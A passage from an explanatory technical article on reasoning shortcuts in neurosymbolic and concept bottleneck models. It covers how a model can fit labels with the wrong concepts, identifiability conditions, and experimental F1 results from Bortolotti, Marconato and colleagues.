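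Every answer is right, so more data of the same kind can't reveal the swap, but it can cause errors when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. When only a pedestrian is ahead, this model's pedestrian value is 0, so the ambulance drives on.

Full correction doesn't reveal the swap either, because the rule then receives the true values and the encoder has no effect on the answer. A partial correction can reveal it. If someone notices the false pedestrian at a red light and changes that value from 1 to 0, both values are 0 and the car drives through the light. Correcting the red light value first would have avoided this, so the order of corrections matters even though full correction is safe.

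Interchange interventions also expose the swap, because they use values that the encoder produces. If the base is an empty road and the source is a scene with only a pedestrian, moving the pedestrian variable from source to base in the high-level model changes the answer to "stop". In the network, the source's value in that position is 0, so the answer remains "go". The network gives the wrong answer for six of the 16 ordered pairs of scenes. But a tester needs the true concepts in both scenes to know the right answers, and that information was missing from training.

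### When the labels determine the concepts

Let g be the true concept values for an input, α(g) the values that the model assigns to it, and β the rules. The model fits the labels if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

A deterministic shortcut is any α that meets this condition but changes at least one g. In the driving example, three scenes lead to "stop", and an unrestricted encoder could map each of them to any of the three. So 3³ = 27 mappings meet the condition, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

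Marconato and colleagues list conditions under which a model that fits the label distribution perfectly must have the right concepts:

- Each input has one correct set of concept values, and these determine its label.
- The rules are correct, and the model applies them.
- If the model divides its probability between two sets of concept values that imply different labels, it is always less confident in its label than if it commits to the better of the two.
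- No deterministic shortcut fits the training data.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. One way to meet it is to use labels that distinguish more combinations of concepts. If the label is 2C₁ + C₂ instead of "C₁ or C₂", each combination has its own label and no shortcut is possible. Restricting the encoder also helps. Suppose the label records whether two handwritten bits differ. If the encoder processes both bits together, there are 15 possible shortcuts, but if it applies the same function to each bit separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

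A few concept labels can remove the remaining ambiguity. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example in which four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only supervision is that the outer two digits add up to 3 and so do the inner two. If every image must get a different digit, eight assignments fit. Labelling the second image as 1 fixes the third as 2 but leaves two possible orders for the outer digits. (Takemura and colleagues count four remaining assignments, but their constraints allow only these two.) Also labelling the first image as 0 leaves only the intended assignment. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) applies the same idea with one labelled image per digit.

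Checking only whether two concepts can trade places can miss a longer cycle that still fits, in which 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether any shortcut remains is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### When the model also learns the rule

Concept bottleneck models usually learn the label predictor as well as the concepts, which creates more ways to predict the right label for the wrong reason. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call these joint reasoning shortcuts. When the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits from 0 to 4 is odd, they count 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it. They prove a similar guarantee for learned rules. If no deterministic joint shortcut exists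 and the other conditions hold, a perfect fit recovers both the concepts and the rule, apart from harmless renaming.

Their experimental results match the theory. They measured success by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When the label was the sum of two digits, a task without such shortcuts, a bottleneck model with no concept labels scored 0.98 for labels and 0.99 for concepts. When the label recorded only whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 for labels and 0.09 for concepts. Supplying the correct rule to another model raised its label score to 0.99, but its concept score was only 0.43.

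Labelling the concepts doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right rule. In another test, Bortolotti and colleagues left out every training pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then fit the data by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, which gives 0 or 1 on the training pairs but −1 on the missing ones. The table shows label scores with and without two kinds of help: labels for all the concepts, and direct training of the label predictor on true concept values.

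| Concept labels | Label predictor trained on true concepts | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Neither kind of help was enough alone. In a model without a side channel, L_int trains the label predictor on true concepts, so these results support combining L_int with concept labels. But the model in the last row still learned an unreliable rule. When Bortolotti and colleagues gave its label predictor the true concepts for the missing pairs, the score averaged 0.69 and varied widely between runs. With the model's own predicted concepts, the average was 0.97, so replacing the predictions with the true concepts made the answers on these pairs worse.
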